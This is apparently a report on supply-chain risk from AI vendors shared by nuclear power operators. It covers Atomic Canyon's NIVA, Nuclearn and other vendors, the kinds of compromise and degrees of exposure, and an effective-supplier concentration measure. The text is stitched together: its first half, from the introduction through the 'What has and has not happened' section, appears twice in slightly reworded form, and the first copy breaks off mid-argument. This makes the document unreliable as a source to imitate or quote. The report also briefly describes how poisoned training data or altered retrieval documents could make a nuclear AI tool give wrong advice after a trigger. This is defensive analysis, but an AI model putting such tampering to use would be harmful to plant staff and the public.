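# How a compromised AI vendor can expose several nuclear facilities

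## Nuclear facilities, their AI vendors and what exposure means

Companies that run nuclear power plants have begun to buy artificial intelligence tools, mostly to search documents, draft procedures and sort maintenance reports. Many buy from the same few firms, so two plants may share a supplier even if they have different owners, are in different countries and have no network connection to each other. Someone who breaks into that supplier can expose both plants at once. Engineers call the general pattern common-cause failure, in which several things that people assumed were independent fail for one shared reason.

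In this report, an AI vendor is a company that supplies an AI tool, model or service to a nuclear operator. A shared supplier is one that two or more operators or facilities depend on, directly or through another party. A compromise is unauthorised access to, or alteration of, a supplier's data, systems or products. A facility is exposed if a compromise elsewhere can reach its data, networks, decisions or equipment, whether or not harm follows. One AI vendor, Nuclearn, has its platform in more than 65 reactors worldwide, according to Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*.

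### Operators, safety and security

The operator is the organisation that holds the licence to run a facility, and it often runs several. In the United States, Constellation Energy operates 21 reactors at 12 plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Counting a vendor's customers can therefore understate how many facilities use its product, since a single contract with Constellation could put the product in front of staff at all 12 plants. Nuclear facilities also include research reactors, fuel factories and the national laboratories that handle nuclear material.

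The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear body, distinguishes nuclear safety from nuclear security, though people outside the industry tend to use the terms interchangeably. Safety means protecting people and the environment from radiation, whatever the cause. Security deals with intentional harm and harm that results from a crime. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) illustrates the difference with counterfeit parts. A fake component that breaks because it is badly made is a safety problem. If someone planted it to give hackers a way in, it is also a security problem.

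The same goes for AI. A model may give bad advice about a pump because its developer trained it poorly, or because an intruder altered its training data. The engineer sees the same words either way. But ordinary testing is much better at catching poor training, because an intruder can make the bad advice appear only after a particular trigger. Case Lackner and Zarka found in April 2025 that the security of AI systems in nuclear facilities had received less attention than their safety or their benefits.

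A facility also has two sets of computers. The business network consists of the office machines and software used for email, personnel records, document storage and work planning. The plant control systems are the computers and electronics that monitor, control or protect the plant, and these are often digital too. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor had the first fully digital control system in 1996, and Case Lackner and Zarka put the share of operating reactors with digital controls at about 40 percent. The share today is probably higher, because their figure comes from a 2013 trade article. Operators put barriers between the two sets of computers, and most of the AI products described below belong on the office side.

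They are still relevant to the plant. Nuclearn says in *Working smarter in nuclear*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, that its customers use its platform to write and validate procedures and to help plan outages, when a reactor is shut for refuelling and repair. People later carry out those procedures on real equipment.

### What an AI product consists of

An AI tool can involve several organisations even if it looks to the user like a single product from one company. In *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, Sheh and Geappen (2025) divide AI tools into data, models, programs and infrastructure. For each component, they distinguish its makers, hosts and users. One organisation may fill several of these roles, or several organisations may share one.

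In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the US nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot that included Constellation. NIVA answers questions about regulations and technical guidance, and finds records of past events at other plants.

Atomic Canyon trained its FERMI family of AI models on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The published description of one of these models, *fermi-bert-1024*, also lists Wikipedia and Books3, a large collection of book texts. The company then refined that model into a search model, *fermi-1024*, using a Microsoft dataset and an outside "teacher" model, whose outputs guided the new model's training. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, provided the computing by awarding the company 20,000 hours of processor time on its Frontier supercomputer.

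The regulator, a government laboratory, Microsoft, the teacher model's developers and an unknown number of Wikipedia editors all contributed to a nuclear search tool before any operator used it. They are lower-tier suppliers, which supply the operator's own supplier. Nothing suggests that any of them did anything wrong, and we know about them only because Atomic Canyon published the details. Sheh and Geappen observe that most developers of large general-purpose models allow little or no tracing of this kind.

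According to the marketplace listing for Atomic Canyon's *Neutron*, the FERMI models are "sentence embedding" models. They turn text into numbers that represent its meaning, so that a search can match ideas as well as keywords. They find records but don't write sentences. NIVA lets users chat with the results, so presumably another model writes the replies, though World Nuclear News does not name one. An operator would want to know which model it is, because a customer who knows the model and its version can watch for announcements of problems with it, as Sheh and Geappen point out for a hospital that buys a chatbot.

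The application is the ordinary software around the model: the screen, the log-in, and the code that passes a question to the search engine and brings back an answer. Atomic Canyon supplies this itself, as a platform named Neutron, which NIVA runs on.

The documents the tool searches are a separate part and need not have been in the training data. NIVA searches material that the whole industry uses, from the NRC, the trade association NEI, the standards body INPO and the research institute EPRI. When an operator installs Neutron inside a plant, it connects to that plant's own licensing papers, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. If an intruder alters a guidance document in the shared material, every plant that searches that material may get the wrong text. A leak of one plant's private records mainly affects that plant.

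If an operator doesn't run these systems on its own computers, they run on computers rented out by a company called the cloud host. Idaho National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has nuclear AI projects with both Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to Nuclear Newswire's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*. Atomic Canyon sells Neutron through Microsoft's marketplace, but that doesn't establish where the product runs, and its first installation at a plant, Diablo Canyon in California, was on site. Nuclearn offers a choice between the customer's own premises and a hosted version in which, it says, every customer's environment is isolated. Each of these environments is a tenant, which means one customer's separate space within a shared service. Good separation should stop one tenant's documents from leaking into another's, but it doesn't protect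 against a bad model that the vendor delivers to every tenant.

Updates are the easiest part to overlook because nobody buys them separately. They can change any of the other parts after the operator has tested and approved the product. Sheh and Geappen imagine a medical-records tablet whose keyboard starts predicting words with AI after a routine update, without the doctors who use it noticing. Refusing updates is not a good solution. The London think tank Chatham House lists two software weaknesses at civil nuclear sites: software that needs frequent patches and software too old to patch.

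An operator could avoid AI vendors by building its own tool. But Case Lackner and Zarka note that it would probably still depend on the same few suppliers for the underlying model and the chips.

### Three kinds of compromise

The IAEA's *Computer Security in the Nuclear World* (2023) defines a cyberattack as a malicious act that aims to steal, alter, destroy or prevent access to its target through unauthorised access to a computer system. It says these attacks threaten confidentiality, integrity, availability or a combination of them. An AI vendor can therefore suffer three kinds of compromise, one for each property.

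- **Data disclosed.** An intruder copies what the vendor holds, such as the documents a plant has uploaded or the questions its engineers have asked.
- **Data or software altered.** An intruder changes the training data, the model, the searched documents or the program code, and the product goes on working, but wrongly.
- **Service lost.** An intruder makes the product unavailable, for instance by locking or wiping the vendor's machines.

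One break-in can cause a loss of service, a disclosure and an alteration. Ransomware groups, for example, often copy a victim's files before they lock them. The three are still worth distinguishing because customers find out about them differently. Everyone notices a lost service within minutes. A customer may learn of a disclosure only when the files turn up online, and may never learn of an alteration.

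An outage can also lead to wrong answers. In Sheh and Geappen's hospital example, the chatbot relies on a specialised medical model and switches to a general one when that model is down. The doctors keep getting replies and don't know that they have got worse. Sheh and Geappen recommend having the supplier configure the chatbot to notify users when the medical model is unavailable. A nuclear tool that combines a specialised model with a general one could fail in the same way, and an accidental outage at the cloud host would be enough to cause it.

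### Four degrees of exposure

Those three kinds describe what happens at the supplier. For the facility, how far the consequences can reach matters most, and it helps to distinguish four degrees of reach.

**Information disclosed** means that outsiders can obtain data about the facility or its staff. TechRadar's *A top US nuclear energy testing facility has been hit* describes a case at Idaho National Laboratory, where the hacking group SiegedSec broke into servers that supported the lab's Oracle personnel software and took employee data.

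**Entry to the business network** means that an intruder can get into the office computers. Attackers did this at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of US nuclear weapons, through a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint document software, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US Nuclear agency targeted in SharePoint hack*. The flaw affected organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers but not those that used Microsoft's cloud, so keeping software in-house is not always safer.

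**Influence on staff decisions** means that people at the facility may act on false information or fail to act because information is missing. The example here has to be hypothetical. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) describes a model that predicts when equipment will need repair. Someone manipulates the maintenance data before the developer trains the model, and the model learns to treat the early signs of a fault as normal. The equipment doesn't break immediately, but staff get no warning of the fault for as long as they use that model.

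**Effect on plant equipment** means that machinery stops, starts or behaves differently. Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* that a British non-nuclear power plant was offline for four days in 2026 after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers. Such an effect need not involve a release of radiation. In an example from El-Khatib and Madani, false vibration readings from a turbine force an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and the operator loses money and reputation.

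A lower degree of exposure does not imply a higher one. In July 2026 a ransomware group posted files about India's Kudankulam plant and labelled them as coming from the contractor Reliance Group, according to The Straits Times' *Files relating to India’s largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (2026). Shrivastav's *Kudankulam Nuclear Plant Data Leak* reports that the plant's operator replied that its safety and security systems were unaffected. The operator has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because obtaining files from a contractor's computers does not give an attacker access to a reactor. The attacker would need some further way in, and anyone who asserts that the attacker had one would need separate evidence.

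An attacker also does not have to pass through the degrees of exposure in order. The intruders at the nuclear weapons agency got into its network but, as far as anyone has reported, took no classified or sensitive data. If a vendor hosts its assistant on its own machines, an intruder there could mislead a plant's engineers without entering the plant's network.

One compromise can therefore expose different facilities to different degrees. Suppose one customer uses a vendor's tool to search public regulations, and another has connected it to its maintenance records. A break-in at the vendor could, at worst, give the first customer some wrong answers about the rules, but it could leak the second customer's plant data. Both are exposed, but neither can decide what to do from that fact alone.

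### What has and has not happened

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which a compromised AI vendor exposed several nuclear facilities. The nearest precedent is an October 2022 ransomware attack on Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago engineering firm that has designed more than 900 power stations and also works on nuclear security. The hackers stole data belonging to several electric utilities. *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2022) repeats CNN's December 2022 report on the attack. Although the breach of one supplier exposed several customers' data, Sargent & Lundy is not an AI vendor, and the utilities were not necessarily nuclear operators.

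I suspect most security specialists would find the absence of a case only mildly reassuring, and there are two reasons to agree with them.

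## Nuclear facilities, their AI vendors and what exposure means

Nuclear power plant operators have begun to buy artificial intelligence tools, mostly to search documents, draft procedures and sort maintenance reports. Many buy from the same few firms, so two plants may share a supplier even if they have different owners, are in different countries and have no network connection to each other. If someone breaks into that supplier, both plants are exposed at once. Engineers call this general pattern common-cause failure, in which several things assumed to be independent fail for one shared reason.

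An AI vendor is a company that supplies an AI tool, model or service to a nuclear operator. A shared supplier is one that two or more operators or facilities depend on, directly or through another party. A compromise is unauthorised access to, or alteration of, a supplier's data, systems or products. A facility is exposed if a compromise elsewhere can reach its data, networks, decisions or equipment, whether or not harm follows. One AI vendor, Nuclearn, has its platform in more than 65 reactors worldwide, according to Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development*.

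### Operators, safety and security

The operator is the organisation that holds the licence to run a facility, and it often runs several. In the United States, Constellation Energy operates 21 reactors at 12 plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A single contract with Constellation could put a vendor's product in front of staff at all 12 sites, so counting a vendor's customers can understate how many facilities are exposed. Facilities also include research reactors, fuel factories and the national laboratories that handle nuclear material.

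The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations system's nuclear body, distinguishes between nuclear safety and nuclear security, terms that people outside the industry tend to use interchangeably. Safety means protecting people and the environment from radiation, whatever the cause. Security deals with harm that is intentional or results from a crime. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) illustrates the difference with counterfeit parts. A fake component that breaks because it was poorly made is a safety problem. If someone planted it to give hackers a way in, it is also a security problem.

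An AI model may likewise give bad advice about a pump because its developer trained it poorly, or because an intruder altered its training data. The engineer sees the same advice either way. But ordinary testing is much better at catching poor training than tampering, because an intruder can make the bad answer appear only in response to a particular trigger. In April 2025 Case Lackner and Zarka judged that the security of AI systems in nuclear facilities had received less attention than their safety or their benefits.

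A facility has two sets of computers. The business network consists of office machines and software for email, personnel records, document storage and work planning. The plant control systems are the computers and electronics that monitor, control or protect the plant. These are often digital. Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor had the first fully digital control system in 1996, and Case Lackner and Zarka put the share of operating reactors with digital controls at about 40 percent. Their figure comes from a 2013 trade article, so the share today is probably higher. Operators put barriers between the two sets of computers, and the AI products they have bought so far seem to be mostly on the business network.

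The products still matter to the plant. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn explains that customers use its platform to help plan outages, the periods when a reactor stops for refuelling and repair, and to write and validate procedures. Somebody later carries out those procedures on real equipment.

### What an AI product consists of

An AI tool may involve several organisations, even if it looks to its user like a single product from one company. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides AI tools into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and distinguishes between those who make, host and use each component. One organisation may fill several of these roles, or several organisations may share one.

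In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the US nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot that included Constellation. NIVA answers questions about regulations and technical guidance and finds records of past events at other plants.

Atomic Canyon trained its FERMI family of models on more than 53 million pages from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The published description of one of these models, *fermi-bert-1024*, also lists Wikipedia and Books3, a large collection of book texts, as training data. The company then refined that model into a search model, *fermi-1024*, using a Microsoft dataset and an outside "teacher" model, whose outputs guided the new model's training. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, supplied the computing by awarding the company 20,000 hours of processor time on its Frontier supercomputer.

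The regulator, a government laboratory, Microsoft, the teacher model's developers and an unknown number of Wikipedia editors all contributed to a nuclear search tool before any operator used it. They are lower-tier suppliers, which supply the operator's own supplier. Nothing suggests that any of them did anything wrong, and their part is on record only because Atomic Canyon published it. Sheh and Geappen observe that most developers of large general-purpose models allow little or no tracing of this kind. They draw a comparison with food, where a manufacturer records the batch number of every ingredient and can recall the right jars when one batch is bad. The AI equivalents are provenance, a verifiable record of where a model, dataset or program came from and who changed it, and a bill of materials, a list of a product's components and their origins. Standards for both are still being developed.

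The training produces the FERMI models, which are "sentence embedding" models, according to the marketplace listing for Atomic Canyon's *Neutron*. They turn text into numbers that represent its meaning, so that a search can match ideas as well as keywords. They find records but don't write sentences. NIVA lets users chat with the results, so presumably another model writes the replies, but World Nuclear News does not name one. An operator would want to know that model and its version in order to watch for announcements of problems with it.

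The application is the ordinary software around the model: the screen, the log-in, and the code that passes a question to the search engine and returns an answer. Atomic Canyon supplies this itself, as a platform named Neutron on which NIVA runs.

The documents that the tool searches are separate from its training data and need not overlap with it. NIVA searches material that the whole industry uses, from the NRC, the trade association NEI, the standards body INPO and the research institute EPRI. Neutron connects to a plant's own licensing papers, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records when an operator installs it there. If an intruder alters a guidance document in the shared collection, every plant that searches that collection may get the wrong text, while a leak of one plant's private records mainly concerns that plant.

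These systems run either on the operator's own computers or on computers rented from another company, the cloud host. Idaho National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, has nuclear AI projects with both Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon Web Services, according to Nuclear Newswire's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing*. Atomic Canyon lists Neutron on Microsoft's marketplace, but the listing doesn't establish where the product runs, and the company's installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California is on site. Nuclearn offers both a hosted version and one that runs on the customer's premises, and told Nuclear Engineering International that it isolates every customer's environment. Each customer's separate space within a shared service is called a tenant. Good separation should stop one tenant's documents from leaking into another's, but it doesn't protect tenants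 from a bad model that the vendor delivers to all of them.

Updates are the easiest part to forget because nobody buys them separately. They can change any of the other parts after the operator has tested and approved the product. Sheh and Geappen give the hypothetical example of a medical records tablet whose keyboard starts using AI to predict words after a routine update, a change the user may not notice at first. Refusing updates is not a good solution either. The London think tank Chatham House lists both software that needs frequent patches and software too old to update among the weaknesses of civil nuclear sites.

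An operator that built its own AI tool instead of using a vendor's would probably still depend on the same few suppliers for the underlying model and the chips, as Case Lackner and Zarka note.

### Three kinds of compromise

The IAEA's *Computer Security in the Nuclear World* (2023) defines a cyberattack as a malicious act that aims to steal, alter, destroy or prevent access to its target through unauthorised access to a computer system. Such attacks threaten confidentiality, integrity, availability or a combination of these. An AI vendor can therefore be compromised in three ways. The first is disclosure of data, where an intruder copies what the vendor holds, such as documents a plant has uploaded or questions its engineers have asked. The second is alteration of data or software, where an intruder changes the training data, the model, the documents the product searches or the program code,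 and the product keeps running but works incorrectly. The third is loss of service, where an intruder locks or wipes the vendor's machines and the product stops.

One break-in can do all of these, and ransomware groups often copy a victim's files before locking them. The distinction is still useful because customers find out about each kind differently. Everyone notices a lost service within minutes, but a customer may learn of a disclosure only when the files appear online, and may never learn of an alteration.

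An outage can also lead to wrong answers. Sheh and Geappen describe a hospital chatbot that relies on a specialised medical model and switches to a general one when that model is down. The doctors keep getting replies and don't know that the replies have got worse. The hospital's remedy is to make the chatbot show clearly when it is running without the medical model. A nuclear tool that combines a specialised model with a general one could fail in the same way, and an accidental outage at the cloud host would be enough to cause it.

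### Four degrees of exposure

How far a compromise at the supplier can reach into a facility varies, and it helps to distinguish four degrees.

The mildest form of exposure is *information disclosed*, in which outsiders can obtain data about the facility or its staff. For example, the hacking group SiegedSec broke into servers that supported Idaho National Laboratory's Oracle personnel software and took data, according to TechRadar's *A top US nuclear energy testing facility has been hit*.

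With *entry to the business network*, an intruder can get into the office computers themselves. According to Cybersecurity Help's *US Nuclear agency targeted in SharePoint hack*, attackers did this at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, through a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. The flaw affected organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers but not those that used Microsoft's cloud, so keeping software in-house is not always safer.

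*Influence on staff decisions* means that people at the facility may act on false information, or fail to act because information is missing. The example here has to be hypothetical. *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (El-Khatib and Madani, 2026) describes a model that predicts when equipment will need repair. Someone manipulates the maintenance data before the developer trains the model, and the model learns to treat the early signs of a fault as normal. Nothing breaks immediately, but the staff get no warning of the fault for as long as they use that model.

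Finally, a compromise can have an *effect on plant equipment*, meaning that machinery stops, starts or behaves differently. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a non-nuclear British power plant was offline for four days after an attack by suspected Iranian hackers. Equipment can be affected without any release of radiation. El-Khatib and Madani give the example of false vibration readings from a turbine that force an unnecessary emergency shutdown, which loses the operator money and damages its reputation.

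A lower degree of exposure does not imply a higher one. In July 2026 a ransomware group posted files about India's Kudankulam plant and labelled them as coming from Reliance Group, according to The Straits Times' *Files relating to India's largest nuclear power plant Kudankulam exposed* (2026). Shrivastav's *Kudankulam Nuclear Plant Data Leak* reports that the plant's operator said the leak had not touched its safety or security systems. The operator has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because access to files in a contractor's data centre does not provide a connection to a reactor. An attacker would need some further way in, and a claim that there was one would need separate evidence.

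An attacker does not have to work through the degrees of exposure in order. The intruders at the nuclear weapons agency got into its network but apparently took no classified or sensitive data. If a vendor hosts its assistant on its own machines, an intruder on those machines could mislead a plant's engineers without touching the plant's network.

One compromise can therefore expose different facilities to different degrees, and a facility needs to know more than that it is "exposed" to decide what to do. Suppose one customer uses a vendor's tool only to search public regulations, while another has connected it to its maintenance records. A break-in at the vendor puts the second customer's plant data at risk, while the first customer's main worry is a wrong answer about the rules.

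### What has and has not happened

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case in which a compromised AI vendor exposed several nuclear facilities. The nearest precedent is an October 2022 ransomware attack on Sargent & Lundy, a Chicago engineering firm that has designed more than 900 power stations and also handles nuclear security issues. The hackers stole data belonging to multiple electric utilities. *Hackers stole data from multiple electric utilities in recent ransomware attack* (Dissent, 2022) relays CNN's account of the breach. The attack on one supplier affected several of its customers, but Sargent & Lundy is not an AI vendor, and an electric utility is not necessarily a nuclear operator.

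The absence of a case is only mildly reassuring, because the products are new and attackers have had little time. Atomic Canyon announced its Diablo Canyon installation, reportedly the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant, in November 2024, and NIVA went out to the fleet less than four months ago. Whether the public learns of an attack also depends partly on luck. CNN learned the details of the Sargent & Lundy theft from a memo it obtained, and published them about two months after the attack.

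The argument that one AI vendor could expose many nuclear facilities has to combine three kinds of documented evidence: breaches of ordinary suppliers to nuclear sites, breaches of AI vendors in other industries, and experiments in which researchers deliberately tampered with models. Each connection between them is an inference, which may hold for one plant but not for another that runs the same tool on its own servers with no connection to the vendor.

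## Which AI suppliers nuclear operators share, and why the overlap is hard to see

The clearest public example of an AI tool that nuclear operators share is NIVA, an assistant that Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026. Atomic Canyon developed it with three industry bodies. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US operators founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, sets performance standards and collects reports of events at plants. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research that electricity companies fund jointly. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) is the industry's trade association and represents it before the regulator, the NRC.

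*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) names INPO as the sponsor and EPRI as the project manager. The oversight committee also includes five operators: Constellation, PG&E, Southern, NextEra and Canada's OPG. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*, three industry bodies picked Atomic Canyon through a competition that opened in 2025. That decision made one start-up's product available to all five operators, which might otherwise have bought five different products, and to every other plant that belongs to the three bodies.

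### What NIVA does

Austin's proposed design for NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the FERMI models search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Nuclear Engineering International reports that each answer cites its sources so that plant staff can check it. This protects well against a model that makes things up, but less well against an intruder who has altered the cited document, because the answer would still match its source.

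The collection includes public regulations, and Axios reports that NIVA also uses proprietary industry information, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. This information makes the tool more useful, but it also gives thieves more reason to steal the collection.

Nuclear Engineering International describes NIVA as including software that scans a plant's private servers, but World Nuclear News attributes access to a plant's own records to Neutron. If the second account is right, a plant that uses only NIVA has not connected its maintenance history to the software, although its engineers may still reveal information in the questions they type.

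Atomic Canyon's next product is a troubleshooting assistant that would suggest possible causes when equipment fails and guide staff through the problem step by step. Austin's schedule from March 2026 had it arriving in the second quarter, but at the August launch the company promised only a pilot later in the year. The assistant would influence decisions more than a search tool does, because staff would consult it when something had already gone wrong and they were short of time.

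EPRI's second troubleshooting tool, TroubleBot, was in beta testing and open to EPRI's members in March 2026 (Czeszumska, 2026, *AI in Action*). Users can upload their own drawings and design documents, and the tool returns a table of supporting and refuting evidence with page references. An operator might well use TroubleBot to check NIVA's future advice, but the two tools would probably draw on many of the same EPRI reports.

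### Availability, adoption and installation

Atomic Canyon announced "fleetwide availability", meaning that member plants are allowed to use NIVA. There seems to be no public figure for how many do. During the pilot, staff needed an INPO login and special permission, and press reports name only Constellation as an early adopter. The number of plants allowed to use NIVA is therefore an upper limit on the number that a compromise of it could reach today.

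Adoption also varies in degree. The American Nuclear Society's *ANS Annual Conference session focuses on AI* reports that PG&E's director of risk and compliance said the company began its work with Atomic Canyon by building a tool to search the NRC's document database. Nuclear Engineering International describes the installation at PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant as an index of more than two billion pages of old technical documents. The two accounts may describe different stages of adoption. An intruder would find mostly public documents in the NRC search tool but the plant's own documents in the index.

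Where an AI tool runs also affects how much a compromised supplier can expose. Diablo Canyon runs Neutron on its own premises, so a break-in at Atomic Canyon's offices should not expose the plant's documents. EPRI takes the same approach with an AI tool for ultrasonic inspection, which finds flaws in metal by sending sound through it. Czeszumska describes a box that plugs into the inspection equipment and keeps all the data local. On-site installation offers much less protection against a faulty model that the supplier sends to every customer.

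Nuclearn sells both hosted and on-site versions of its platform. The figure usually quoted is the number of reactors that use the platform, so we can't tell from it how many of them keep documents on a shared service.

### Other vendors with several nuclear customers

In September 2025, Nuclearn reported that its technology was deployed in more than 60 nuclear reactors across North America (*Company's technology is already deployed in 60+ nuclear reactors across North America*, 2025) and more than 65 worldwide. Taken at face value, these figures leave only a handful of reactors outside North America, but that estimate is rough because both figures are minimums.

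In August 2026 NuScale, which designs small reactors, announced that it was deploying Nuclearn's AtomAssist to search its engineering and licensing documents, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). A future owner of a NuScale plant could then depend on Nuclearn through NuScale's work without signing a contract with Nuclearn.

Blue Wave AI Labs is the best example of a vendor linked to two named operators. It makes ThermalLimits.ai, which forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. Blue Wave shared a 2025 IAEA innovation award for the tool with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, which have different owners. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Constellation signed an agreement with Blue Wave in February 2022 covering its whole fleet of boiling water reactors. Engineers use Blue Wave's products to plan fuel reloads, so a wrong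 forecast would affect the reactor more directly than a bad document search would.

Westinghouse, which designs reactors and services existing ones, has its own AI system, HiVE, and an assistant called bertha. Westinghouse (2025) credits the data company Databricks with helping to build them. Google Cloud's *Westinghouse to Accelerate U.S. Nuclear Reactor Construction and Enhance Operations* (2025) adds Google as a partner for both existing and new plants. The Google products include the Gemini model and the BigQuery data store, according to Tomorrow's World Today. An operator that bought this system from Westinghouse, a company it may have known for decades, would also take on Databricks and Google as lower-tier suppliers.

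There is less evidence from outside North America. OPG's seat on the NIVA committee shows Canadian interest in the tool, but doesn't establish that OPG's plants use it. EPRI is probably the most important link between continents. EPRI says more than 80 percent of the world's nuclear fleet, across 25 countries, is represented at its research meetings, and Czeszumska presented TroubleBot to a European audience in Madrid. The French reactor company Framatome spoke about its AI work at an NRC symposium in March 2026, but a talk is weak evidence of which plants use the products. Operators in Asia and Europe may share vendors just as much but publish less about it in English.

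### Why the overlap stays hidden

Nuclear operators often don't know which companies their AI suppliers rely on. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", borrowed from earlier researchers, for this limit on what an organisation can see beyond its own contracts. For example, neither the model that writes NIVA's answers nor the company that hosts NIVA appears to be public. The operators on the oversight committee may well know both, but an operator that only signs up for the service may not. Contracts can require suppliers to disclose this information, but an operator has to think to ask for it.

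The overlap can be even harder to see when operators build their own tools. Southern Nuclear's staff have developed AI agents, or assistants for particular jobs. One finds records of past events for maintenance teams, and another, built by a safety manager at the Vogtle plant, answers questions about safety procedures. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports more than 850 active users. The company rightly calls the agents "internally developed", but they run on Microsoft Copilot.

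Microsoft's *AI for nuclear energy* lists these agents beside a product from the start-up Everstar, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a tool that Idaho National Laboratory uses to assemble safety reports. Someone counting AI vendors would probably list the three under different names, but a serious compromise at Microsoft could reach all of them. Microsoft has also built products on OpenAI's models, in a partnership that is no longer exclusive, so the supply chain has at least one more tier below Microsoft.

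Chips are another shared dependence. PG&E's installation at Diablo Canyon uses Nvidia technology, according to American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*. Nvidia has also invested in Atomic Canyon and is Microsoft's partner in the nuclear programme. A shared chip maker is probably a weaker link between facilities than a shared cloud host, which stores its customers' documents and can change the machines they run on. A chip maker normally has no access to either after the sale, but a flaw in its chips or the software that comes with them would still affect everyone who uses them.

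Regulators' files contain little information about which AI suppliers nuclear operators share. Slider and Voelsing (2025), in *Nuclear Industry Use of AI*, told the NRC that AI had hundreds of uses across all plant departments, and that many current uses fell outside NRC requirements because they only find information or automate office work. An operator that needs no approval for a tool files no application, so no public document names the supplier.

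Public information about shared AI suppliers can be hard to connect. Slider and Voelsing called the future NIVA the "Nuclear Industry Large Language Model", and an INPO speaker had already presented a "Centralized Nuclear Industry Artificial Intelligence Model" in March 2025, according to NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. This was probably an earlier stage of the same project. NEI and the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes have also been testing a shared tool that checks documents against regulations. A search for AI companies could easily miss it, because a trade association offers it and a consultancy makes it.

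Finally, staff may use public chatbots without telling anyone. An engineer who pastes part of a procedure into a personal account has given the plant a new supplier that has no contract with it and isn't listed in any inventory. There don't seem to be published figures on how common this is at nuclear plants, but it probably happens sometimes, given how many office workers use chatbots. Some operators may block chatbot websites on work computers, but that doesn't stop staff from using their phones.

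### The effective number of suppliers

One measure of the overlap is the effective number of suppliers, 1/Σs², where s is each supplier's share of the plants. The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration. Its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same concentration.

Suppose twelve plants divide equally among four AI vendors. Each vendor has a share of 0.25, the squared shares add up to 0.25, and the effective number of vendors is 1/0.25 = 4, which matches a simple count. The effective number is lower when the shares are unequal. If one vendor served nine of the plants and the other three served one each, it would be about 1.7.

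In the equal-split example, three of the four vendors use a model from the same developer, and the fourth uses another developer's model. The two developers have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so the effective number of developers is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6. If all four vendors rent their computers from one cloud host, the effective number of hosts is 1.

An operator in this example that changed vendors to avoid depending on the same company as its neighbours would still share their cloud host. Moving the tool onto its own servers would help more. If three of the twelve plants did that, and we count each as its own host, the cloud host's share would fall to 0.75 and the effective number of hosts would rise from 1 to about 1.7. The model developers' shares would stay the same.

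The figure counts a plant that uses a tool to search public regulations the same as one that uses it to plan fuel reloads. It also doesn't account for how likely any supplier is to be compromised, so it can't give the probability that several plants are compromised together. Calculating it requires knowing the shares, which nobody appears to have published for nuclear operators at any tier. That is unsurprising, given how much of the overlap is hidden.

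### A map of the AI industry

The closest thing to such data covers the AI industry as a whole. Cen and colleagues started with 36 developers of large AI models and platforms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Databricks. Their program searched Google for each developer's deals and partnerships, month by month, from November 2022 onwards. A language model then extracted the relationships between organisations from the pages, along with the type and direction of each. By October 2026, the team had collected over 13,000 documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping those that appeared only once or twice.

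The researchers checked the language model's work by comparing 50 randomly chosen relationships with the original pages. Forty-five were fully correct, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and in one the model had recorded a completed deal as proposed. That is good accuracy for an automated map, but 50 is a small sample, and the check could not find relationships that the model had missed.

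The team then measured concentration among companies with established ties and found that the best-connected tenth accounted for about 80 percent of the relationships. The map contained 740 computing and hardware companies, but their effective number was only 18.4. The effective number was 27.6 for the 1,204 AI model companies and 38.2 for the 559 data companies.

These shares are based on the number of relationships, so a small trial may count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. But the shares overstate how central the 36 starting companies are, because a search that begins with them will find more deals that involve them than deals between other companies.

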